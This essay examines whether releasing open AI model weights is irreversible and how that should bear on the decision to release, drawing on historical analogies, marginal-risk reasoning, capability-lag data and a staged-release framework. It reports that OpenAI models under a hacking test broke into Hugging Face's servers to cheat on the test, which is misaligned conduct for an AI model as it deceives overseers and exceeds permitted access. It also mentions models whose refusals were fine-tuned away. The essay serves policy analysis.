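People who argue about open models have preferred other comparisons. Meta has relied heavily on the comparison with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made this analogy directly in a statement accompanying one of the Llama releases. Nobody can recall published code either, and much of the internet runs on it without disaster.

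The analogy with open-source software works well for the benefits of sharing but less well for safety. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and publish a correction, but they cannot read the numbers in a weights file that way. Users of ordinary software also have a strong reason to install corrections, because a flaw usually endangers their own computers. A fraudster has no such reason to switch to a safer model. Lawfare prefers the term "open-access AI" for models with published weights.

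Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and spent much of his career promoting free software and culture, made a far darker comparison in an interview reported in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He likened an open-weight model to a "bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it. The warning carries some weight because it comes from a supporter of openness. But unlike a bomb, which has one main purpose and works once, a model has many uses, most of them harmless, and any number of people can use it any number of times. The comparison conveys how bad the worst case could be, but not how likely it is.

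### Rabbits in Australia

An invasive species is like published weights, and unlike carbon dioxide, in that a few survivors can restore the whole population. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. By 1950 Australia had perhaps 600 million. The authorities then introduced myxomatosis, a viral disease that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the population fell to around 100 million. But the survivors bred, later generations were more resistant, and milder strains of the virus became common. Rabbits are still a serious pest in Australia.

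Killing five sixths of the rabbits reduced the problem only temporarily because the survivors bred. Carbon dioxide does not multiply, so removing five sixths of it would permanently remove five sixths of the problem. A takedown that leaves a few copies of a model online can fail as the rabbit killing did, because people can copy the ones that remain.

However, the comparison with rabbits exaggerates how readily model weights spread by themselves. Rabbits breed whether or not anyone wants them to, while weights multiply only when people copy them. If people lost interest in a model, its copies would gradually disappear as disks failed and owners cleared space. The comparison also understates how easily someone can hide weights, because files are much harder to find than rabbits.

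Smallpox shows what a complete recall would require. The disease once infected millions of people a year. Health workers ended its natural spread in 1977, although two laboratories still hold samples of the virus. Infected people could be recognised by their rash, and vaccinating the people around each case stopped the virus from spreading. Most patients and their families also wanted to be rid of the disease. A copy of a model has no visible sign like a rash, and its owner usually wants to keep it.

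### The DVD code

A published secret is the closest match for model weights. Both cost almost nothing to copy, can be spread again from a single copy, and have no effect until a person uses them. DeCSS, a program the film industry tried to suppress, is a well-documented example.

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could play them. In October 1999, a program that removed the encryption appeared on the internet. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written it with two people whose names never became public. The program let people copy films, but it also helped Linux users, who had no licensed player at the time, to play DVDs they had bought.

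The industry sued almost immediately. In January 2000 judges in New York and California ordered defendants to stop publishing the program. The hacker magazine *2600* removed it from its website but linked to other sites that offered it. People also printed the code on T-shirts, and one programmer rewrote it as a long poem in haiku. In August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios and also banned the magazine's links. He compared the program's spread to an epidemic that passes from person to person, in which eliminating the original source achieves nothing.

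The studios won that case on appeal in 2001 but could not restore the secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned the order there because the industry had not shown that the information was still secret at the time of the order. The court cases may have kept the program off some mainstream sites, but anyone who wanted it could find it.

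The harm was smaller than the studios had feared. Copying DVDs became easy and the studios failed to withdraw the program, yet DVD sales in the United States kept growing for several years. No one can know how many more discs the studios would have sold if the program had never appeared.

Files for printable guns spread in a similar way, with higher stakes. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic pistol that fired a single shot. Within days the US State Department told the group to take them down. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites. Users still needed a 3D printer, ammunition and some skill, much as users of a very large model need expensive processors. Hobbyists have since published plans for more powerful weapons, so removing the first design would not have ended access to plans for printable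 guns.

Neither case matches weights perfectly. DeCSS had a single function that its users knew, whereas a model can do thousands of things, some of which people may discover only years after its release. An engineer could also read the plans for the pistol and judge how dangerous it was before building it.

The DVD case also helps in thinking about harm. The studios could have limited the damage by changing the encryption, but only by making millions of existing players useless. The makers of Blu-ray, which replaced the DVD, planned for leaks. When someone published a secret key in 2007, the makers could stop using it on new discs, although old discs stayed vulnerable and hackers kept finding other keys. A model that can exploit a flaw in server software poses a problem like Blu-ray's, because engineers can repair the flaw. A model that helps someone make a new virus is closer to the DVD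 problem, because doctors cannot update everyone's immune system as quickly as a company can update its servers.

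## Does a released model become more or less dangerous with time?

The danger from a published model can change even though its weights do not. Engineers repair flaws the model could exploit, and developers publish better models. Meanwhile, people learn to get more out of the same weights, and the computers that run them become cheaper. For most models the danger probably fades within a few years, but this is much less likely if the model can help someone cause a harm that has no quick defence, such as a pandemic.

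### What a release adds to existing risk

Arguments that old models become harmless usually rely on marginal risk, which is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year through a certain kind of fraud and would steal $103 million if a developer published a new model. The model's marginal risk is the extra $3 million a year, even if the criminals switch to it for every fraud they commit.

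Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that earlier studies of misuse each covered only part of the question, and that the evidence was too thin to say how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. They proposed a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists.

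The Firefox browser's code is public, so a repair can appear there before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, usually keeps its detailed reports of flaws private for several months after repairing them because some users are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

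| Step | Applied to the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal studies a published repair and attacks users who have not yet received it. |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Skilled people can already do this by hand, and a hosted model might help them if its safeguards fail. |
| List existing defences | Firefox can update itself, and Mozilla withholds the details of flaws. |
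| Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 produced attacks for about $1,000 each. To judge the difference, one also needs the cost without it. |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it. |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | The test measures what criminals could do, not how many of them would do it. |

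Most assessments fall short at the fourth step. Tse and colleagues consider marginal risk a useful idea, but note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. They add that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm a model will eventually do, because people may later improve it or weaken its safeguards.

The result also depends on what counts as already available. If a hosted model can write attack code, an equally capable open model adds a lot of risk when the hosted model's provider blocks nearly everyone who asks for such code, but much less when the safeguards are easy to get around. A fair comparison therefore uses what criminals can actually get from the hosted model, which is harder to measure than a benchmark score.

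### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The best open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. During that time, a new and dangerous ability exists only on the computers of companies that can monitor and restrict its use.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged behind the world's leading model by four months on average. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and measured the lag from the latest date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The test was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in only 5% of the repeated calculations that Epoch AI used to allow for uncertainty. If the open model had to have the higher score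 outright, the lag would be six months.

The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models.

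*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

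The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than a weaker Anthropic model on the long one. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no staff trying to stop the intruder, so we can learn little from these tests about attacks on well-defended companies.

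Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model had failed by chance, but not if it couldn't do one of the steps.

Later results show how much the lag depends on who does the testing. In August, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than the leading hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI combined several cyber tests and placed the same model 6 to 7 months behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest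 closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

If closed models become dangerous in some field in January, a six-month lag means that an open model may be equally dangerous by July. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. It also cautions that past lags cannot predict when open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

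### Why an old model can stop mattering

DeepSeek's V3 was one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024, scoring 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By April 2026, another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had scored 151.6. The difference is more than twice the average gap between open and closed models. A criminal who can run either model has little reason to choose V3, so V3 now adds very little risk, even though its files are still just as easy to copy.

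However, another model now poses the same danger. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January that can help people break into banks, and a competitor publishes an equally good one in June. From June onwards, the first model makes almost no difference, because its users could switch to the second. Its marginal effect is limited to the break-ins between January and June and their consequences, but banks are no safer in July than they were in March.

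Banks become safer only when their defences improve. Firefox's defences improved in April 2026, when Mozilla released an update that fixed 271 flaws, all found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Once users install the update, attackers can't use any model to exploit those flaws, whether it is open or closed, old or new.

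Mozilla had access to Mythos before any open model was known to be as capable, and AISI hopes other defenders will use the lag as Mozilla did. Few organisations are as well placed. Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send Firefox updates directly to users, whereas a hospital scanner or a home router may run for years without a security fix. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, which an old model can still search for. Fixes protect against particular attacks, so they have to continue for as long as people use the software.

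### How old weights gain new abilities

Outsiders can improve old weights with little data and computing power. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published s1, a model they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released openly in September 2024. They used 1,000 questions with worked reasoning that they had generated with a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors.

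On the 30 problems of a difficult American mathematics competition, the original model solved 8 and the fine-tuned version solved 15. The fine-tuned model sometimes stopped working on a problem too soon, so the team's program added the word "Wait" to its reasoning whenever it was about to finish. The model then continued and often corrected its own mistakes, which raised the score to 17 without further changes to the weights.

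Alibaba's model had therefore more than doubled its score within five months, without Alibaba's involvement. A safety test in September 2024 would probably have missed this potential, because developers had only just begun to train models to reason at length. The gain was in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the same method might not double a model's skill at making weapons.

DeepSeek achieved a broader improvement with far more resources. It trained its reasoning model R1 from the base weights of V3, which it had also published. On Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2, about 9 points more than V3. Epoch AI estimates that total training computation rose by only about a fifth. Other well-equipped laboratories could also have trained V3 further.

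Better tools can also improve a model's results without any further training. Mozilla attributes its success in finding flaws partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering them, running many at once, and filtering out false alarms. Engineers can apply many of these methods to models that are already public.

Falling prices let more people run the same files, which matters most for models that are now too large for home computers. Small models are also improving. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. These were mostly new models, not old ones that had become easier to run. In both cases an ability that once required a data centre ends up on a desktop computer, so the result is similar for defenders.

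Improvements to old weights often make little difference in practice because a newer open model is already better. When s1 appeared, DeepSeek had just published R1, which scored higher on the same competition. But this depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. If governments stopped all such releases, the best existing weights would remain the best that criminals could get, and every new method of improving them would make a practical difference. A ban would prevent the release of more dangerous open models, but it would also keep the current ones relevant for longer.

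Some abilities would stay dangerous even if nobody improved the model. If a model can guide a novice through making a known virus, its instructions will still work in twenty years, even if better models have appeared by then. The danger would fall only if something else changed, such as the materials becoming harder to buy or more people becoming immune.

### Small increases across many releases

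Marginal risk is also a less reliable measure when developers apply it to one release after another. Each new model adds to what is already available, so the next developer compares its own model with a more dangerous starting point. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose that every new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the models before it. Twenty such releases multiply the risk by

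1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

Each developer could truthfully report a 5% increase in risk, but together they would have raised it by 165%. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, which may have slightly increased biological risk, was one such step, because the next developer could include gpt-oss in its baseline.

The risk builds up this way only if each model is slightly better than the last, as has generally happened. One remedy is to compare every model with both its latest competitors and a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2024. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend has changed how much risk a release can acceptably add.

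The starting point should sometimes change, though. If defences improve by more than 5% between releases, the total risk falls even though each model makes attacks easier. Tse and colleagues therefore compare a release's danger with society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same model could be acceptable in a country with well-protected hospitals but not in one without them.

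### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

A public dispute in July 2026 centred on whether defences will keep up. The success of Kimi K3 had alarmed American companies, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations published a letter against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August, including OpenAI, which had not signed at first.

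Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practise against them. Open models let many separate teams find and repair flaws. The letter adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

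A break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month supported the letter's argument. OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability had broken into the company's servers to find material that would help them cheat. OpenAI says the models used stolen passwords or keys and previously unknown flaws. SC Media reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions from the break-in.

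Hugging Face first asked hosted models to analyse the records; Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

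The case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when a hosted one won't, even if the open model isn't the best available. But this was one investigation, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. A provider could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Companies that cannot send their records to anyone else would still need a model they can run themselves, and Hugging Face advises them to have one ready before an attack.

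Attackers can use open models too. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream reported in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out a series of actions. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report does not establish that open weights made the attack possible.

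Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Delangue may be right about large online services that can update every server at once, and Papadatos about the many organisations that rely on old equipment and have few security staff.

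Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. In a reply on the company's website on 27 July, he wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that Anthropic had never sought to ban open models. He accepted that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but he thought it at least as likely that wide access to powerful models would help attackers more than defenders.

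His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might enable someone to quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development.

The signatories' defensive examples come from computer security, while Amodei's strongest example comes from biology, so much of what each side says can be true. The letter does not explain how a hospital or vaccine maker would use an open model to respond to a new virus faster than an attacker could spread it. Amodei describes what future models may do but gives no measurement of how much current ones help. Both sides have money at stake, and Axios reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its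 business.

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, and he says such tests should settle the question. The tests can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but they are less suited to predicting whether defenders will be ready in five years, because that also depends on vaccine factories, hospital budgets and decisions nobody has made yet.

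### When an irreversible release leads to irreversible harm

An irreversible release leads to irreversible harm only if several conditions are met. Someone willing to do the harm must obtain the weights and be able to run them. The model, as released or after further training, must give them help they could not easily have got elsewhere. They must succeed before defences are in place, and the damage must be irreversible, such as deaths. If any of these conditions is not met, the release can still be a mistake, but it will not cause irreversible harm in this way.

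Permanent copies matter because they give these conditions more time to come together. If p₁ is the chance that the release causes a disaster in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then over n years

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a released model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in its first year. If that chance then halves every year, because newer models or better defences make the old weights irrelevant, the cumulative chance stays below 2%, however long the copies survive. If it stays at 1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches about 40% after 50 years. If it doubles every year, because people keep finding ways to improve the model, the cumulative chance reaches 28% after only five years. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether the yearly risk rises or falls can matter more than its level at release.

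The image generators that offenders use to make sexual images of children have probably met the conditions already, and no software update protects the victims. A language model that finds flaws in browsers is less likely to meet them, because repairs reach most users within weeks. An attack that shuts down a hospital in the meantime could still kill patients. A model that could help a novice start a pandemic would be the worst case, since one success might be enough to cause a disaster and the world would have no defence ready. Even then, companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and governments can prepare to produce vaccines faster. Both measures would lower the yearly chance of disaster even while every copy of the model still existed.

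## How should irreversibility count in the decision to release?

At release, nobody knows whether the yearly risk from a model will rise or fall, but a developer that waits may learn more and can still publish later. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. Their main result is that an irreversible step needs a larger expected benefit to justify it than a reversible one does. How much larger depends on what the developer would learn by waiting and on what other developers do in the meantime.

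### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to build on wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. An owner who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that the owner should subtract something from the expected benefit of building to account for this irreversibility, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly showed that people who replace every uncertain outcome with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

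The amount to subtract is the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists only if waiting brings new information that could change the decision, so a developer that will release the weights regardless of its test results has no option value to lose.

A small example with two periods shows how this works for model weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings society benefits worth 10 in each period. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw that nobody has found yet. If it does, the benefits stop in period two and the flaw causes damage worth 150. The expected value of publishing immediately is

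publish now = 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 10 + 9 − 15 = 4

Never publishing is worth 0, so a developer who sees only these two choices should publish. But suppose the developer can spend period one testing the model, learns for certain whether it has the flaw, and publishes in period two only if it is safe:

wait = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up a certain benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 15, so it comes out 5 ahead. A developer could do better still by hosting the model in period one and switching it off if the flaw appears:

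host = 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

The hosted launch brings the early benefit and avoids the damage, but this figure is optimistic. It holds only if hosting is as useful as publication, even to users who cannot send their data to a provider, and if the provider notices the flaw before anyone exploits it. If hosting brought only half the benefit in period one, and the developer published the weights in period two once it knew they were safe, the total would be 5 + 9 = 14, which is still far better than publishing at once.

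The same arithmetic gives the highest risk a developer should accept. If the only alternative is never publishing, publishing now is worthwhile as long as the chance of the flaw is below 12.5%. If the developer can wait and learn, the chance has to be below about 6.7%. In this example, irreversibility cuts the acceptable risk almost in half but does not rule out publication.

These values are for society as a whole. A developer that considered only its own profit would publish too readily, because other people would bear most of the 150.

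### What a delay can teach

In the example, one period of testing reveals any flaw. Real tests are less reliable. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe."

If the tests catch a flaw only some of the time, the developer will sometimes publish a flawed model after waiting. With r as the chance that the tests catch a flaw that is there, waiting is worth

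wait = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 150 = 15r − 6

At r = 1 this gives 9, as before. Waiting is better than publishing now only if the tests catch more than two thirds of such flaws. If they catch fewer than 40%, publishing after the tests is worse than never publishing.

Good tests may also become harder to design as models improve. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in the same month as Krueger's speech that, even with extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could keep looking for problems after launch and respond to them. The developer of an open-weight model with the same uncertain test results would have to decide whether to release it without having that option.

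Another difficulty is that some information comes only from publication. The landowner in Arrow and Fisher's paper learns about the land's value by waiting, whether or not anyone builds. But outsiders need a model's weights to study its internals, so a developer that keeps its model private may learn less about it than one that publishes.

Sharing the weights with selected auditors can provide some of this information, although LLaMA leaked from a similar arrangement. A hosted launch also helps by showing what ordinary customers ask for and which attacks get past the filters. It does not show what a model can do once someone has fine-tuned away its refusals, so the developer has to test altered versions separately. A delay is most useful when the developer has decided beforehand which of these things to learn.

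### When a rival will publish anyway

Now change one assumption. Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model in period two whatever happens, and that it has the same flaw if the first model does. The benefits and the damage in period two will then occur in any case. Publishing now is still worth 4, because a second model with the same abilities adds nothing. Waiting is worth

wait = 0 + 9 − 15 = −6

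| Choice | Nobody else publishes | A rival publishes in period two |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, and publish only if safe | 9 | −6 |
| Host now, and switch off if flawed | 19 | 4 |

The developer who waits prevents nothing and loses the benefits of period one, so there is no longer a reason to wait. The hosted launch does as well as publishing now if hosting brings the full benefit. If it brings less, publishing now is best.

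A developer can rarely be certain what a rival will do. If the chance that the rival publishes is q, waiting is worth 9 − 15q, which beats publishing now as long as q is below one third. That condition is hard to meet in an industry where open models follow the leaders by a few months. If two developers each think the other is 40% likely to publish regardless, this fear will lead both to publish now and get a result worth 4, although they could have had 9 by waiting.

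OpenAI faced a rival of this kind in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse, and it published smaller versions over the following months. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published the original in November, when withholding it could have protected almost nobody because the copy was already public.

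The argument that a rival will soon release a similar model anyway is easy to abuse, because a developer who wants to publish can nearly always name a competitor. The argument works only if the rival's model is about as capable, will arrive soon, and will be released regardless of what the first developer does. If the rival publishes two years later, waiting would have prevented the harm done in those two years. Defenders could also use that time to repair software that the model can attack, which would reduce the damage even if the rival's release were certain.

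### Precaution and the losses from withholding

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about irreversible harm, mostly in environmental law. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the option of preventing it while they learn more. The amount should depend on the size of the possible harm and the cost of the precaution. He defended this narrower principle over the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any action that might cause serious harm. He argued that the strongest form gives no guidance because doing nothing can also cause serious harm.

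Sunstein also pointed out that people use "irreversible" in more than one sense. Sometimes they mean that a step closes off later choices, as in Arrow and Fisher's analysis. The word can also mean that a loss, such as the extinction of a species, is so grave or so unlike other losses that nothing could make up for it. In a trivial sense every event is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time.

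Publishing weights always removes the option of withholding them later, but it doesn't always risk a grave loss. Spending a year testing a small translation model would make little sense because the testing would prevent almost no harm. Under Sunstein's narrower principle, the permanence of the copies is a reason to ask how bad the worst plausible outcome is. If it is very bad, a developer should accept the drawbacks of delay even when that outcome's probability is uncertain.

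Supporters of open models object that withholding weights also causes lasting losses. Tse and colleagues list several groups who might bear them. Speakers of less common languages may wait years for a company to adapt its hosted model to their needs, when they could have adapted an open one themselves. Clinics without a reliable internet connection cannot use a hosted model. If a few companies control the best models for long enough, they may gain a position that no later release can undo. A death for lack of a diagnosis is as irreversible as a death caused by a cyberattack. Sunstein made the same point about environmental rules, which can require spending that cannot be recovered if the rule proves unnecessary.

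This objection is correct, and the example can account for it. The benefit of 10 that a developer gives up by waiting is already a permanent loss. If the delay also did other lasting damage worth more than 5, publishing now would be better than waiting. Publishing and waiting both have irreversible effects, so the irreversibility of one is not enough to decide between them.

The developer can end the losses from withholding a model's weights on any day by publishing them, but it can't end the losses from a harmful release. Launching the model as a hosted service also reduces the losses from withholding, since most users can have the model while testing continues. This is a good argument for short delays but a weaker one for long ones. A company that earns money from its hosted service has a reason to keep finding more to test, and a delay it describes as temporary may last for the model's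 whole useful life. A developer could guard against this by stating in advance what test results would lead it to publish.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

The example so far has had one careful developer and perhaps a rival, but in reality a few dozen companies may be able to build a similar model. Each has to guess whether publishing it would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, showed that if any member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, even if every member is well-informed and means well.

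Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers independently assess whether to publish it, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, at least one developer wrongly judges the model safe enough and publishes it. With a single developer, the chance of this mistake would be 10%. Adding developers does not change the group's average judgement, but it makes the outcome depend on the most optimistic member.

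Buyers at auctions face a similar problem. If several oil companies bid for the right to drill in the same place, the highest bidder is probably the one that most overestimated how much oil is there. Experienced bidders therefore offer less than their estimates suggest. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend comparable restraint. Members of a group can pool their evidence before anyone acts, and each can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. They can also agree to follow a rule, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with the result.

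If nine competent laboratories have kept similar weights private, the tenth should take this as some evidence that it has missed a danger. The evidence is weak, though, because the nine may have kept their weights private to protect their income. Competing companies find it harder to pool evidence than scientists on a committee do, because test results can reveal trade secrets.

The 65% figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Companies that rely on the same public benchmarks would tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them would be less likely to include a lone optimist. But if those benchmarks miss a danger, all ten may misjudge the model. The bias would reverse if ten governments could each veto a release, because the most pessimistic government would decide and useful models would stay private too often.

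The curse also applies to hosted models, since an overoptimistic company can launch one without asking anyone. But the company can switch the model off if evidence later shows that the launch was a mistake.

### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Few developers have written down how irreversibility should affect their own releases. The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed attempt involving a company that publishes leading models. Three of its authors work at that company, Z.AI, and five at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. The framework places each model in one of three zones, based on both how it behaves when released and what people could turn it into.

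A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of their effects. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection. The developer might host the model while deciding whether to publish the weights, give the weights to vetted researchers, or widen access in steps. In the red zone, the model has crossed a threshold in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

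Hosted models have zones too, but they can safely be more capable before leaving the green one. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability limits for open weights because publication gives the model to everyone at once, including groups with as much money and skill as the developer, and removes the filters that would reduce some of the risk. Trained refusals do little to resist tampering, so the developer has to judge the model by the most that such a group could get it to do.

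The limits can also change. Where people use the model, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do can all raise the danger. Developers weigh these factors against society's resilience. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to raise the limits over time if the open-model community became good at finding and dealing with threats.

The amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. If it exceeds them, the developer should run the most intensive tests and bring in outside auditors, because nobody has seen such abilities in public use before. A model well below the frontier needs only simpler checks. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change, including a change in the method of release, such as offering a hosted model for download.

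A developer that discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to the ecosystem, meaning the platforms and companies that distribute, alter and run the copies. Elsewhere in the framework, they discuss measures such as identity checks on download sites, monitoring by companies that host the model, and sharing early warnings of misuse. These might protect many people from a moderately dangerous model, but they would do little against someone who already has a copy and wants to build a weapon. The framework's main protection against that person is its stricter limit before release.

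The framework does not quantify this limit, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That is reasonable given how little anyone can measure, but it does not solve the unilateralist's curse. A developer that classifies its own models can honestly but too optimistically place a yellow model in the green zone, and no one has the power to overrule it.

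### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's own model GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last. Z.AI had reason for caution because the model's skill in cyberattacks had grown faster than the company expected, according to its documentation page, *GLM-5.3*. The skill came from exercises in finding software flaws that Z.AI had added to the training, and the model began to plan complete attacks instead of only spotting isolated flaws.

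Z.AI's figures show the largest gains in the most dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of this, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, but only about 7 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on a test of finding flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78.0% on the exploitation test. Both GLM models were built on the same base, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.AI also worked with Chinese security teams to run its models on real software, and reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, one of them about 40 years old. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified the benchmark results.

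Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners would have access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Wagner gave feedback on the framework, so he was not an independent observer.

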